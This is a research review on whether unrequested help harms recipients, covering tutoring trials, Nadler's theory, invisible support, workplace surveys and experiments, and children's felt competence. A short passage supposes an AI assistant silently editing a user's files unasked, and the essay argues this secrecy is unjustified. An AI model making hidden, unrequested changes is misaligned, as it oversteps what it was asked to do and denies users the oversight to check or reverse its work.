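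The tutoring trials address the objection about skill because they tested students after the hints had stopped. In Maniktala and colleagues' trial of predicted need, students who had received unrequested help were faster without it than students who hadn't received any. But the hints left students most of the work, so the result doesn't extend to a colleague who finishes the slide or an assistant that writes the whole deck.

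The reply about whether people welcome the help is weaker. Someone who thinks people get too little help could say that turning down useful advice is the same mistake as failing to ask for it. That may be true of some people, but if every refusal is treated as a mistake, no refusal can be evidence against the view. Using a hint doesn't show that a student welcomed it, either. Maniktala and colleagues designed their unfinished steps to look like a required part of the exercise, partly to get round students' wish for autonomy. Students could delete the steps but did so only twice in the trial, and the researchers suspect that they didn't know they could, which would make the help close to imposed.

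Classrooms also make it easier for unrequested help to succeed. Students enrolled to learn, so they share the tutor's aim. Automatic hints hardly single anyone out, and students owe no one a favor for them. The analyst, by contrast, did not sign up to be taught, and she may well be the only person in the office whose slide changed overnight.

When someone doesn't know that a figure in her work is wrong, the case for telling her is much stronger than the case for fixing it for her. She couldn't have asked about the error, but once a colleague mentions it, she can correct the figure herself and keep her argument. Pointing out a problem does less for someone who knows she is struggling and is afraid to admit it. Offering help spares her from raising the subject, but she still has to say yes.

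## The view that how help is given matters more than who starts it

One colleague might send the analyst a note that says "check the March figure," and another might rewrite her slide overnight, both without being asked. People who hold the third view think the lack of a request matters less than what the help leaves her to do and what it suggests about her. The note leaves the correction to her, while the rewrite leaves her nothing to do and may suggest that she couldn't have fixed the slide herself.

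On this view, if she asks how to make the chart clearer and her colleague takes the slide away and finishes it himself, she may feel as small as if she had never asked. A rule that helpers should wait for a request wouldn't prevent this, because it addresses who starts the help and not how it is given.

### Solutions, tools and status

Nadler, a co-author of the threat-to-self-esteem model, introduced the distinction between dependency-oriented and autonomy-oriented help in the late 1990s. In his account, dependency-oriented help provides a full solution, which implies that the recipients could not have contributed to it, while autonomy-oriented help provides tools, which implies that tools were all they lacked. A small hint counts as a tool, and so would a lesson in chart design.

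Nadler argued that help also expresses and changes who ranks above whom. Giving full solutions preserves the helping group's advantage, while giving tools lets the recipients catch up. He expected high-status groups to prefer giving solutions, especially when they feel their position is under threat. He expected low-status groups to accept solutions fairly readily if they regard the ranking as legitimate and stable, but to avoid such help or accept only tools if they think the ranking is unjust and can change. Nadler also acknowledged that people help out of altruism and empathy, not only to seek dominance.

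The account was about groups, but it is easy to apply to the office. An analyst who sees her colleague as a mentor might accept the finished slide as a favour. If they are competing for the same promotion, she might wonder why he didn't just tell her about the figure.

Nadler reports an experiment by Samer Halabi in which the effect of identical unrequested help depended on who gave it. Halabi had 164 Arab high-school students in Israel take what they thought was a knowledge test from the Ministry of Education. The experimenter introduced himself as either an Arab or a Jewish employee of the ministry and gave some students the solutions to difficult questions without being asked. With a Jewish experimenter, students who got solutions rated their self-worth at 5.2 on average, compared with 6.0 for those who got none. With an Arab experimenter, the averages were 5.7 and 5.5, which is not a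 reliable difference.

Nobody had asked for help in either case, so the lack of a request cannot explain the harm by itself. Halabi's experiment shows that the relationship matters, but it didn't test whether tools would have hurt less, because students received either full solutions or nothing. Nadler also warns that the results may not carry over to other countries because relations between Arabs and Jews in Israel are unusual.

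In a similar experiment by Peleg, 48 Arab and 48 Jewish women could ask the experimenter for help with a test. The Arab women asked for less help from a Jewish experimenter than from an Arab one (averages of 2.1 and 4.6), while the Jewish women asked for about the same amount from both. If helpers always waited to be asked, people would get the least help from those they least like to depend on, even though those helpers may have the most to give.

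People have some reason to infer what a helper thinks of them from the kind of help they get. Flynn (2014) summarises experiments by Nadler and Lily Chernyak-Hai in which people helped an online partner who had supposedly done well or badly on an earlier task. They tended to give guidance to partners they expected to do well and answers to those they expected to do badly. So an analyst whose colleague gives her a finished slide, rather than advice on making one, may be right to think the colleague doubts her ability.

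People who need help can influence how others see them by the kind of help they ask for. In another of the experiments, observers watched a video of a student who asked either for instruction in the mathematical principles or for worked answers. They thought better of her when she asked for the principles, and the improvement was larger when she was poor than when she was wealthy.

### What people infer about the helper's motives

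In *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help*, Shi, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether recipients suspect the motives that Nadler described. In three experiments, 677 participants in China read about technological aid to their country from an unnamed "Country X". The aid was mostly technology licences and staff training in one version, and mostly finished products and critical components such as chips in the other.

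In the first experiment, participants who read about finished products thought Country X cared more about keeping its status and less about China's interests than did those who read about licences and training. They also rated it less warm (3.58 versus 5.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, *d* = 1.18) and, by a smaller margin, less competent (*d* = 0.64). The description may have exaggerated the effect, because it called the finished products "monopolistic", which already suggests self-interest.

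In the second experiment, Country X also asked China for help. Country X seemed least warm when it mainly supplied finished products but asked for research and technology licences in return. A colleague who always finishes other people's slides but wants them to teach him their methods might come across similarly.

The third experiment varied how much the help mattered. Some participants read about aid with chip design, which the text described as vital to many industries, and others read about aid with olive oil. For chips, participants saw Country X as warmer when it offered licences and training than when it offered finished products, and those who saw it as warmer were more willing to have China keep accepting its aid. For olive oil, the kind of aid made no detectable difference to how warm Country X seemed.

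Shi and colleagues found that the kind of help mattered more when the stakes were high, so necessary help is at particular risk of refusal when it comes as a finished solution. An analyst might not care who formats the lunch rota, but she might distrust a colleague who takes over the slide her promotion depends on. The researchers also conclude that the more necessary help is, the more likely people are to refuse it, which they call a "help-receiving paradox." Their experiment does not support this broader claim, because they do not report that participants were less willing overall to accept help with chips than with olive oil.

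That comparison goes beyond the evidence, since people may be more suspicious of foreign governments than of colleagues. Asking about motives also seems to have encouraged suspicion. When the third experiment left those questions out, the kind of help had less effect on warmth, even for chips.

### Help that recipients don't notice

If help hurts because of what it implies about recipients, then help they don't notice should benefit them without hurting them. Psychologists call this *invisible support*. The term also covers help that recipients notice but that is so subtle they don't think of it as help.

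Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler tested the idea in *Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress* (2000). They followed 68 couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar examination. Each day for about a month, the examinees recorded their mood and whether their partners had given them emotional support, and the partners separately recorded whether they had given any. Support counted as invisible when the partner reported giving it but the examinee did not report receiving it. Examinees tended to become more depressed when they reported receiving support. They did best when the support was invisible.

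A mismatch between the partners' diaries is an imperfect measure of whether support went unnoticed. An examinee in a good mood may forget that her partner encouraged her at breakfast, while one in a bad mood may both need more encouragement and remember it. Analyzing day-to-day changes in mood reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Bolger and David Amarel therefore turned to experiments in *Effects of Social Support Visibility on Adjustment to Stress* (2007). In three studies, they told women students they would have to give a speech. Another woman, who was working with the researchers but posing as a participant, then gave some of them support. In one comparison, she gave it either visibly, by advising the speaker directly, or invisibly, by asking the experimenter a question that contained the same advice, as if she needed it herself. Invisible support left the speakers less distressed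 than no support, while visible support did not help or made them feel worse. Speakers who got visible support were more likely to think the other woman doubted their ability, which partly explained the difference.

None of the speakers had asked for advice, so the experiments compared two ways of giving unrequested help. The disguised advice was also only a hint, and the speaker still had to write and deliver her own speech.

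Later research suggests that invisible help is not always better. For *When Visibility Matters* (2013), Yuthika Girme, Nickola Overall and Jeffry Simpson filmed 61 couples discussing personal goals and had observers rate the support each partner gave. People who were distressed during the discussion felt more supported when they received more visible emotional support, perhaps because they needed to see that their partner cared. Visible emotional support had drawbacks for people who weren't distressed. Invisible emotional support made no difference to how people felt about the discussion, but it predicted more progress towards their goals over the following year.

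The type of support matters as well. In another diary study of couples before a bar examination, Patrick Shrout, Cynthia Herman and Bolger (2006) found that examinees felt worse after receiving emotional support but better after practical support. Cooking dinner for an examinee saves her a chore and is unlikely to make anyone think she doesn't know the law.

Invisible help is ethically difficult because the recipient cannot refuse what she doesn't know about. If she would rather not have had it, the help is imposed, and the helper never finds out because she never complains. In Bolger and Amarel's experiment, the helper hid only the purpose of her advice, and the speaker heard it and could ignore it. A colleague who quietly corrects the analyst's sales figure hides the act itself, so she presents a number she has never seen. She has no reason to check it if he got it wrong, or to copy figures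 more carefully next time if he got it right.

An AI assistant could do the same in every file it can open. The analyst might be happy with her slides, but that would not justify the secrecy. People already accept silent corrections from software, such as a phone that fixes their spelling, but they know that the phone does this, and they can see the result and switch the feature off. An assistant could similarly be tactful without being secretive if the analyst agreed to that kind of change beforehand and could easily look up and reverse each one. The activity view that OpenAI added to its dots in December partly meets these conditions, provided that users look at it. The experiments on disguised advice did not test whether invisible help would still spare people's feelings if they knew it might be happening.

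### Timing against takeover

Baker tested the third view against the first in a dissertation at Michigan State University. In the first of two studies, 1,163 students imagined being a project manager who had a report due the next day and was unsure how to write its technical and financial sections. In some versions a co-worker offered to help, and in others the student considered asking. The co-worker would either explain the sections or take them over. Baker also varied the workload and the co-worker's stated motive (to help people, to impress the boss, or none). Each student read one of the 24 versions.

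Takeover had by far the largest effect of anything Baker varied. It lowered students' willingness to accept the help by 0.52 points on a five-point scale and accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in their answers. The co-worker's motive accounted for about 2 per cent, mainly because students were less keen on help from someone who wanted to impress the boss than from someone whose motive they didn't know. Whether the co-worker had offered or the student had thought of asking made no detectable difference.

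Students also expected to feel less competent and less autonomous if the co-worker took over (by 0.42 and 0.36 points), while timing made no difference to autonomy. People who think helpers should wait expect unrequested help to threaten autonomy in particular, so this result is a problem for their view. Takeover also didn't bother students more when the help was unrequested. But students only imagined these feelings, and in research with children, hints lowered felt ability about as much as answers did.

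The result for timing is also weaker than it looks. The co-worker never did anything without consent, so Baker compared an offer with a possible request, rather than help given without consent, like the overnight rewrite, with an actual request. Students also barely noticed the difference between the versions. When Baker asked whether they had requested the help, the version they had read explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in their answers. This is unsurprising, since thinking about asking for help is different from asking for it. The study is good evidence that people mind a takeover more than an offer, but it provides little evidence about help given without an offer or a request.

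In the second study, Baker followed 99 full-time employees for up to five weeks. Each Monday they described their most important task, and on Thursday they reported whether they had asked for help with it or a co-worker had offered. They said they had accepted the help in 95 per cent of the 154 cases where they asked for it and 91 per cent of the 124 cases where it was offered. Whether help was requested or offered was again unrelated to anything else Baker measured, so he combined the two kinds of help in the main analysis.

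Among these employees, a co-worker's motive seemed to matter more than whether the co-worker took over. For each extra point on a rating of how much the co-worker cared about helping, employees felt 0.37 points more competent and 0.24 points more autonomous. Each extra point on a rating of how much the co-worker took over went with 0.11 points less autonomy and no reliable change in how competent employees felt. But employees rated the help and their own feelings in the same survey, so someone who liked a co-worker may have rated both higher. The third view is compatible with either factor mattering more, since both are part of how a person helps.

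Both studies also suggest that the usefulness of help matters, as well as how it is given. Students' willingness to accept help depended more on how useful they thought it would be than on anything Baker varied. About 30 per cent of the employees' written comments about help described something specific that they needed and often couldn't get. One wanted two more people on the project, so a more tactful offer would not have helped him much.

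### Seven ways for help to go wrong

Gray and colleagues asked 116 people to describe a time when someone had tried to help them at work but had not helped. They sorted the answers into 11 types and kept seven of them when they developed a questionnaire. The table gives each type's share of the incidents. Gray and colleagues did not study whether a request would have prevented these incidents, so the last column is inferred from their definitions of the types.

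| Type of help | What goes wrong | Share of incidents | Would a request prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing | The helper forces unwanted help on the recipient | 6% | Usually |
| Shortsighted | The helper takes over without teaching the recipient | 3% | Only if she asks to learn |
| Critical | The recipient feels insulted or attacked | 9% | Sometimes |
| Partial | The help is incomplete, imprecise or unclear | 23% | No |
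| Undependable | The help is late, unreliable or badly done | 19% | No |
| Conflicting | Several helpers give different advice | 2% | No |
| Uncomforting | Attempted sympathy fails to comfort | 1% | No |

Most of the remaining incidents involved impractical advice, such as a solution that ignored the organisation's hierarchy. A request wouldn't prevent that either.

Some of the critical help would not have been given if helpers had waited to be asked. One employee felt insulted by advice to do things she was already doing, and people rarely ask for such advice. But a colleague can also answer a sensible question with contempt. Asking may even make undependable help worse. If the analyst's colleague promises to finish the chart by Thursday, she stops working on it, and when he forgets, she has less time than if she had never asked. Asking several people can also easily lead to conflicting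 advice.

These figures suggest that a missing request is a minor problem, and *When Help Is Draining* (2023) also found that partial help was the type most consistently linked to burnout. But Gray and colleagues asked about help that hadn't worked, so people would have left out a perfectly good slide that they resented. They also put each incident into only one type, so help classed as badly done may have been unrequested too. In one incident, a waiter was busy when a colleague greeted one of his tables for him. She skipped several of the restaurant's required steps, and the diners turned out to be inspectors, so he failed the evaluation. He might have been grateful if she had done it properly, but if she had asked him first, he could have warned her about the steps.

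Shortsighted help is the type closest to Nadler's dependency-oriented help, and whether a request prevents it depends on the wording. An analyst who asks "can you fix this chart?" invites her colleague to take over, while one who asks "can you show me how to fix it?" does not. A colleague who starts without being asked has to guess which kind of help she wants.

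## Is a missing request harmful in itself? Evidence from workplaces

Suppose the colleague changes slide six exactly as the analyst would have asked, but before she has said anything. If a missing request is harmful in itself, she should still feel a little worse than if she had asked. The psychological case for waiting to be asked depends on this happening fairly often. Someone who thinks people get too little help can accept that it happens occasionally, while someone who thinks the manner of helping matters most would expect the analyst to hardly notice that she hadn't asked.

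Most of the evidence comes from workplaces, where adults often help each other and researchers can ask them about it the same evening.

### Experiments on imposed and unrequested help

Deelstra, Peeters and colleagues (2003), in *Receiving instrumental support at work*, studied how 48 temporary office workers reacted to imposed practical help, and whether their reactions depended on how much they needed it. The researchers measured the workers' feelings about themselves and the interaction, as well as their physical responses. Imposed help generally produced negative reactions, but the effect was neutral when workers had a problem they couldn't solve.

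Gray and colleagues report that after imposed help, the workers' heart rates rose and their respiratory sinus arrhythmia fell. Respiratory sinus arrhythmia is the normal quickening and slowing of the heart with each breath, and it tends to shrink under stress. Bodily measures are useful here because a polite temp may write on a questionnaire that she was glad of the help even if she wasn't. But they are not very specific, since a person coming to your desk for any reason can raise your pulse.

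The neutral result fits poorly with two of the views. Unrequested help didn't make a worker feel better even when she had a problem she couldn't solve (though it may still have got the work done, which a measure of reactions would miss). But her need was enough to keep her reaction from being negative, even though she hadn't asked for the help. Perhaps relief and annoyance cancelled each other out, in which case imposing the help still did some harm. Or perhaps she felt little of either. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how she would have reacted to the same help if she had asked for it, but the hypothesis that Deelstra and colleagues tested concerned only imposed help.

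Harari, Parke and Marr's *When Helping Hurts Helpers* (2022) compares anticipatory help, which is unrequested, with reactive help, which is requested. Two of its four studies were experiments with a simulated workplace scenario. In a third, workers recalled their own experiences of help, and the fourth was a field study of consultants at a multinational firm. In all four, employees were more likely to feel threatened by anticipatory help from higher-status co-workers, and they viewed the helper more negatively as a result.

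Marr explains the results in Maryland Smith Research's *When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (2021). Recipients may take the offer as a sign that they are doing something wrong, or suspect that the helper is challenging their position. Help from a peer can have this effect too, but help from a subordinate doesn't seem to.

Subordinates are an exception even though their offers are also unrequested. If the missing request alone caused the harm, an intern who offered to help a director would threaten her as much as another director would. It seems more likely that people draw conclusions from unrequested help, and that an intern's offer gives the director little reason to think she is failing. Marr's advice to helpers fits this explanation. She suggests presenting the offer as part of an exchange, for instance by saying "you did my charts in March, so let me do yours". This seems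 to reduce the threat, even though nobody has asked for the help.

This offers the colleague little reassurance, though, because most help at work comes from peers. Among the employees Baker followed, peers gave 70 per cent of the help, while supervisors and subordinates gave 15 per cent each. Baker found no link between the helper's rank and how employees rated the quality of the help, but in that analysis he combined requested and offered help and did not measure threat.

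### People who ask usually want help

Comparisons of requested and unrequested help have a common flaw. People who ask for help usually want it, while people who get it without asking may not, so the two groups differ in how often they wanted help as well as in whether they asked for it.

Suppose that people rate how they feel after being helped, and that a request and a wish for help each add a fixed amount to the rating. Then the gap between the two groups is

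gap = *r* + *w*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *r* is the effect of the request itself, *w* is the effect of wanting the help, *p*₁ is the share of people who wanted it among those who asked, and *p*₀ is the share among those who didn't ask. Say that 95 per cent of the people who asked wanted help, compared with 60 per cent of the others, and that wanted help feels two points better than unwanted help. Even if the request makes no difference at all (*r* = 0), people who asked will feel 0.7 points better on average. It would be easy to mistake this for the harm done by a missing request.

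Random assignment normally solves this kind of problem, but not in a vignette experiment. A participant who reads that she asked a colleague to help with a budget also learns that she wanted help. If she reads instead that the colleague offered, she has to decide whether the person in the story was coping. Randomly assigning the request therefore doesn't separate its effect from the effect of wanting help.

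A scenario can avoid this by making the need equally clear in every version, as Baker's did. That may be one reason Baker found no effect of timing, although Harari and colleagues did. Another may be that nobody in his scenarios had made a request.

Asking for help may also make people want it, if Greenberg and Saxe are right that people infer their need from having asked. If so, a researcher who waits until after the help has arrived to measure how much people wanted it, and then adjusts for this statistically, will remove part of the request's effect. It is safest to ask people whether they want help just before they get it.

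The flaw matters because people who want help don't always ask for it, as written comments from Baker's employees suggest. Of about 1,250 statements, 17 per cent were about co-workers being too busy to help or not knowing that the writer had a lot to do. Another 4 per cent expressed a fear of burdening others, such as "I feel like I am imposing if I ask for help". An unrequested offer might well have pleased these employees. A further 22 per cent expressed confidence or a wish to manage alone, and an offer might have irritated the employees who wrote them. Baker had specifically asked employees why they hadn't requested help or hadn't been offered any, so these percentages don't show how common each attitude is in general. They do show that people who don't ask have different attitudes to help, and a study that treats them all alike will average over those differences.

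Recipients also distinguish between useful help and necessary help. Baker had people rate help on five pairs of adjectives from Deelstra and colleagues, such as useful or not useful. In the student study, ratings on four of the pairs were closely correlated, but ratings on the fifth, how necessary the help was, did not fit with the rest. The scale's reliability, which would be 1 if all the answers agreed perfectly, was 0.51 with the necessity pair and 0.85 without it. An analyst could thus call the new chart useful and still think she would have managed without it.

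### Surveys of unwanted help

*When help is not wanted* (Schulz, Fay and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by asking 279 employees directly about offers of help they didn't want. Those who got such offers from co-workers or supervisors felt more frustrated in their needs for competence and autonomy. The more frustrated employees also ruminated more about work in the evening and found it harder to switch off.

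In a second study, Schulz and colleagues surveyed 165 employees twice, two weeks apart. Unwanted offers were again associated with both kinds of frustration at the time, but only frustrated autonomy predicted more rumination later and, through rumination, more trouble switching off. An analyst who feels that her colleague is taking over her work may therefore still be thinking about it at bedtime, while one who only feels less able may not. These findings are correlational, however, and someone who can't stop thinking about work may also be quicker to see an offer as interference.

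In an earlier study that Gray and colleagues review, Beehr, Bowling and Bennett (2010) linked three kinds of support at work to strain: help that people didn't want, help that made them feel inadequate, and support that made them dwell on how stressful their job was. For example, a friendly supervisor who keeps saying how dreadful the workload must be can make it seem worse. This last kind of support can go wrong even when nobody is taking over anything or doubting anyone's ability.

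Gray and colleagues compared more kinds of failed help. They sorted the incidents into types, then surveyed 176 employees in various occupations and 496 nurses about how often their co-workers gave each of seven types. The table shows correlations among the nurses for imposing help and for the two most frequent other types, which are partial help (incomplete or unclear) and undependable help (late or badly done).

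| Outcome among nurses | Imposing help | Partial help | Undependable help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings about the job | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Burnout | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Frustration at work | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Physical symptoms, such as headaches | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Satisfaction with co-workers | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.61 |
| Felt competence | −0.16 | −0.30 | −0.18 |

Nurses who got more imposing help were worse off on every measure, but the links were weaker than those for the other two types. When Gray and colleagues entered all seven types into one analysis, imposing help no longer predicted any bad outcome among the nurses. Among the 176 employees, it still predicted lower satisfaction with co-workers, but no other bad outcome.

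Imposition may still be harmful. If a colleague takes over a nurse's dressing change unasked, that is both an imposition and a takeover, and the harm has to be attributed to one or the other in a combined analysis. The two overlapped a good deal in this sample (a correlation of 0.57), and one of the statements used to measure unhelpful support is about co-workers completing tasks "that I want to do myself". The analysis even suggested that imposed help went with slightly higher felt competence among nurses when the other types were held constant, but such reversals are common when several measures overlap, so this one is weak evidence.

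The nurses also may not represent their profession well. The researchers sent about 100,000 e-mails and got 496 complete answers. Many of the addresses were out of date, but nurses with a complaint about their colleagues may also have been more likely to take part. And because the survey took place at a single time, it can't rule out that burnt-out nurses simply judged their colleagues' help more harshly. When Gray and colleagues adjusted for bad mood, unhelpful support as a whole still predicted every outcome, though less strongly in most cases.

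The wording of the items is the biggest difficulty in determining whether a missing request is harmful in itself. An item in the section on imposing help reads, "My coworkers provide unwanted guidance when I don't ask for it." A nurse who agrees with it reports both that the guidance was unwanted and that it wasn't requested, and no analysis can separate the two.

Other surveys use even broader categories. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Why your help is unhelpful*, treat unhelpful support as a job demand and examine how it might reduce people's engagement with their work. Their examples are unwanted help and help that a colleague gets wrong. Ponsteen and Holm (2026), in *Whose helping hurts?*, surveyed 157 working adults about support that seems unhelpful or subtly devaluing, and examined whether it matters if the support comes from co-workers or supervisors. Requested help can also be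 wrong or disrespectful, so a link between these categories and low engagement or a wish to resign would be weak evidence that a missing request is harmful in itself.

*When Help Is Draining* also separated the types of help, using three samples totaling 826 employees. It linked partial help to burnout and found that critical and uncomforting help explained more of the variation in negative mood than the other types did. Imposing help was not the type most strongly linked to either outcome.

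### Does the missing request reduce autonomy?

Theories about freedom and autonomy give the most weight to a missing request, so its effect on people's sense of freedom and autonomy should be the easiest to find. Schulz and colleagues found that unwanted offers were associated with frustrated autonomy and that the frustration seemed to last. In Baker's two studies, the timing of help made no difference to autonomy.

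These findings may differ because Schulz and colleagues asked about *unwanted* help, while Baker compared unrequested with requested help. People seem to lose autonomy when they get help they don't want. If they welcome the help, it may not matter much to them that they didn't ask for it. This explanation fits self-determination theory better than it fits the idea that a missing request is harmful in itself, since the theory is about whether people endorse what happens to them. An analyst can endorse an offer she didn't ask for if she is happy to accept it.

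Baker's null result comes from a comparison in which about 580 students read each version of the timing, which gave it a good chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.16. A smaller effect would hardly justify a rule for helpers. But the measure was rough, with a reliability of 0.68 among the students and as low as 0.58 in the employee study, for week-to-week changes after requested help. This kind of noise makes real differences look smaller.

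Both studies also concern offers, as does the one by Schulz and colleagues. An offer leaves the decision with the recipient, even if she finds it annoying. The experiment with temporary office workers is the only one here in which helpers clearly imposed their help, and recipients reacted negatively unless their need was severe. So the evidence that a missing request does little harm to autonomy applies much better to a colleague who offers to work on a slide than to one who has already changed it without asking.

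### Days with too little help

If unrequested help were a major source of strain at work, people might be most tired on days when they got more help than they wanted. In *When Help Hurts*, Paoletti-Hatcher, Misisco and King (2024) tested this with 59 workers over two weeks. The workers reported how much help with their work they had wanted from colleagues and how much they had received, and before bed they rated how emotionally exhausted they were.

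The simplest analysis would subtract one amount from the other, but this assumes in advance that too much help is the mirror image of too little. Paoletti-Hatcher and colleagues used *polynomial regression*, which keeps the two amounts separate. In its usual form, it predicts exhaustion (*E*) from the help that a person wanted (*D*) and the help that she received (*R*):

*E* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*D*² + *b*₄*DR* + *b*₅*R*²

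The squared terms allow the curve to bend. If people did best on days when they got exactly the help they wanted, exhaustion would be lowest where *D* equals *R* and rise on both sides. If only a shortage mattered, exhaustion would rise only on the side where people got less help than they wanted.

The researchers had expected people to do best when the help they received matched the help they wanted. They found that people were more exhausted on days when they got less help than they wanted. Despite its title, the study is evidence that getting too little help hurts people. Unlike most studies of requests, it measures directly how much help people wanted, although it doesn't show whether the helper or the recipient spoke first. Its main weakness is that a terrible day can make people want more help and also exhaust them, whether or not anybody helps.

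In *How Do Coworkers Aid in Coping with Emotional Exhaustion?* (2019), Xiu, Zhang and colleagues collected 345 daily reports from 69 workers in China over five days. Employees were less exhausted on days when their co-workers helped them more. Psychological availability, the sense of having enough energy and attention for one's work, partly explained the link. This study likewise counted help regardless of who started it, but it suggests that the ordinary mixture of requested and unrequested help in an office does people more good than harm.

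Baker's employees also reported less progress on their main task in weeks when they neither asked for help nor received an offer. The reported coefficient was −2.91, which would be a fall of almost three points on a five-point scale. That is hard to believe, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Weeks without help may also have differed in other ways. For instance, employees waiting for someone else's decision might have made no progress and had nothing for anyone to help with.

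None of these studies shows that people would have liked the missing help if it had come unasked. But they do limit how far one can generalise from surveys of help that went wrong. Researchers who ask about unwanted guidance will find people who resent guidance, but they won't learn about the times when a co-worker noticed someone struggling and said nothing.

### Costs that don't depend on the request

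Help can be tiring or threatening even in studies that don't separate requested from unrequested help. Zhan and colleagues had 127 employees of a Chinese bank keep a diary for ten working days. On days when the employees received more help, they felt more grateful but also more drained. Gratitude was associated with doing more for colleagues and the bank, while feeling drained was associated with minor misbehaviour, such as daydreaming or dealing with personal matters during working hours.

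In *Status Threat or Grateful Reciprocity?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 252 employees in China to study how people who have been helped then help others. In the first week, participants rated how much task-related help they got from colleagues and how threatened they felt their standing in the team was. A week later, they reported how much they had helped colleagues directly and how much they had taught them to solve task-related problems.

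Employees who received more help felt somewhat more threatened. On seven-point scales, each extra point of help received went with 0.16 points more status threat, and each extra point of threat went with 0.46 points more direct help given to others. The link between receiving help and feeling threatened was clearest among people who saw their workplace as highly competitive (0.24 points) and not reliably different from zero among those who didn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that threatened employees give solutions because it makes them look competent without making their coworkers more competent. An analyst who felt diminished by the rewrite might fix a junior's spreadsheet without showing him how.

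But people who had received more help also did more teaching, by 0.39 points for each extra point of help. Threat reduced this slightly, by about 0.03 points. The researchers didn't measure gratitude, so we can't tell whether people taught because they were grateful, because they had learned something worth passing on, or because they worked in friendly teams. They also measured help and threat in the same questionnaire, and an employee who already feels insecure may be more aware of how often others help her.

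Wu and colleagues didn't separate requested from unrequested help, so their study can't show that requests make a difference. But it is a reason for caution about studies that measure only unrequested help. If such help makes people feel threatened, part of the threat may come from being helped at all, and people who ask for help may feel it too.

Requests may also matter to helpers. Lee, Bradburn and colleagues (2019), in *The Benefits of Receiving Gratitude for Helpers*, collected 232 daily reports from 54 employees and found that people received less gratitude for help they had started themselves than for help they were asked for. This is mainly evidence about how helpers fare. A colleague who doesn't say thank you may resent the help, but she may also not have noticed it or realised that it took effort. And people who ask for help usually want it, so they have more to be thankful for.

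### An experiment with four groups

To separate the effect of asking for help from the effect of wanting it, researchers need people who want help but haven't asked for it, and people who have asked for help but don't want it. Someone in the second group might be an analyst who asks a colleague for the March figure, then finds it in an old e-mail before he brings it to her.

An experiment could create both groups. Office workers would each get the same difficult task on a computer, with one crucial fact missing and a human helper available by message. After a few minutes, they would answer a private on-screen question about whether they wanted help, and only those who said yes would continue. A randomly chosen half could request help before the helper wrote to them, while the helper would write first to the rest. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would find the missing fact shortly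 before the help arrived, so that most of them would no longer want it. The experimenter would check this by privately asking again whether they wanted help. Everyone would then get the same hint, worded identically.

| | She has asked | She hasn't asked |
|---|---|---|
| She still wants help | A | B |
| She no longer wants help | C | D |

Each letter stands for the average reaction in that group, with higher numbers for better reactions. A − B is the harm done by a missing request when the help is welcome, and C − D is the harm when it isn't. The harm done by unwanted help is A − C for people who asked and B − D for people who didn't. Ordinary studies of requests come closest to comparing A with a mixture of B and D, so they can't separate the two harms.

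If a missing request is harmful in itself, group B should do worse than A, and D worse than C. If only wanting the help matters, A and B should do equally well, and so should C and D. A missing request might also matter only when the help is unwelcome, in which case D would do badly and the other groups fairly well. That could happen because someone in group D would have to wonder why the helper had come, while someone in group C would know, though she might be slightly embarrassed at having troubled him for nothing.

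Existing studies cover parts of the table. Baker's scenarios come closest to comparing A with B, and they suggest that any gap is small, at least for offers. Deelstra and colleagues studied something like B and D, and found that imposed help was harmful when people had little need of it but did no detectable harm when they were stuck. Together, these results fit the possibility that the harm is concentrated in D. But needing help is not quite the same as wanting it, and the two studies differ in so many other ways that this conclusion is only a guess.

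The experiment would need about 785 people across its four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small average effect of a missing request (*d* = 0.2). It would need about four times as many to have the same chance of detecting that the effect was larger by 0.2 when the help was unwelcome. It could use fewer people if each participant did several tasks under different conditions, but participants might then begin to expect the helper.

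A fifth group that wanted help but received none would show whether unrequested help is better than nothing, which matters most to people who think others get too little help. The study would also need to vary the helper's behaviour. In one version he could ask the participant whether she would like a hint, and in another he could correct her work on the screen while she watched. The study could easily vary his status too, by introducing him as a trainee, a fellow participant or a senior analyst. If Harari and colleagues are right, the gap between A and B should nearly disappear when he is introduced as a trainee.

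## Does unrequested help make people feel or become less competent?

The overnight rewrite might make the analyst feel less competent, reduce her skill, or both. Experiments with children have mostly measured how competent the children felt, while recent experiments with AI have mostly measured skill.

### Children who heard that they needed help

The most careful evidence on felt competence comes from *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025), which reports three experiments with 619 children aged 7 to 9 in the Netherlands. Sierksma and Brummelman preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had any results. Each child solved six puzzles that had a missing piece. A computer then told every child, regardless of their answers, that three were right and three were wrong, and that a researcher would think about whether they needed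 help. After 30 seconds, the child learned that the researcher had supposedly decided they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help with the seventh puzzle, though the choice was actually random.

Across the three experiments, children who got the answer rated their ability at the puzzles 0.32 points lower on a six-point scale than children who got no help, and children who got a hint rated it 0.29 points lower. Both are standardised differences of about 0.3. Helped children also thought they needed more help, by 0.81 points after an answer and 0.72 after a hint.

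The Dutch results suggest that hints spare a child's feelings somewhat but lead her to much the same conclusion about her ability as answers do. This is surprising if the manner of helping matters most, because a hint implies that the child can manage the rest. The children liked getting a hint better than getting the answer, and only the answer reliably made them like the puzzles less. Of the 202 children who got the answer, 53 later misreported what help they had received, and 32 of those said they had had none. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect shame, though they did not measure it. Shell and Eisenberg had found earlier that girls, but not boys, felt less smart and more upset after answers than after hints. They had no unhelped group, however, so they couldn't tell whether hints did any harm.

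The pooled figures hide large differences between the experiments. The table compares helped children with unhelped ones.

| Experiment | Children | Felt ability after an answer | Felt ability after a hint | Difficult puzzles chosen, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science museum, 2020 | 251 | −0.59 | −0.42 | Not measured |
| Video call, 2021 | 194 | +0.05 | −0.12 | No reliable difference |
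| Science museum, 2022 | 174 | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.78 (answer), −0.73 (hint) |

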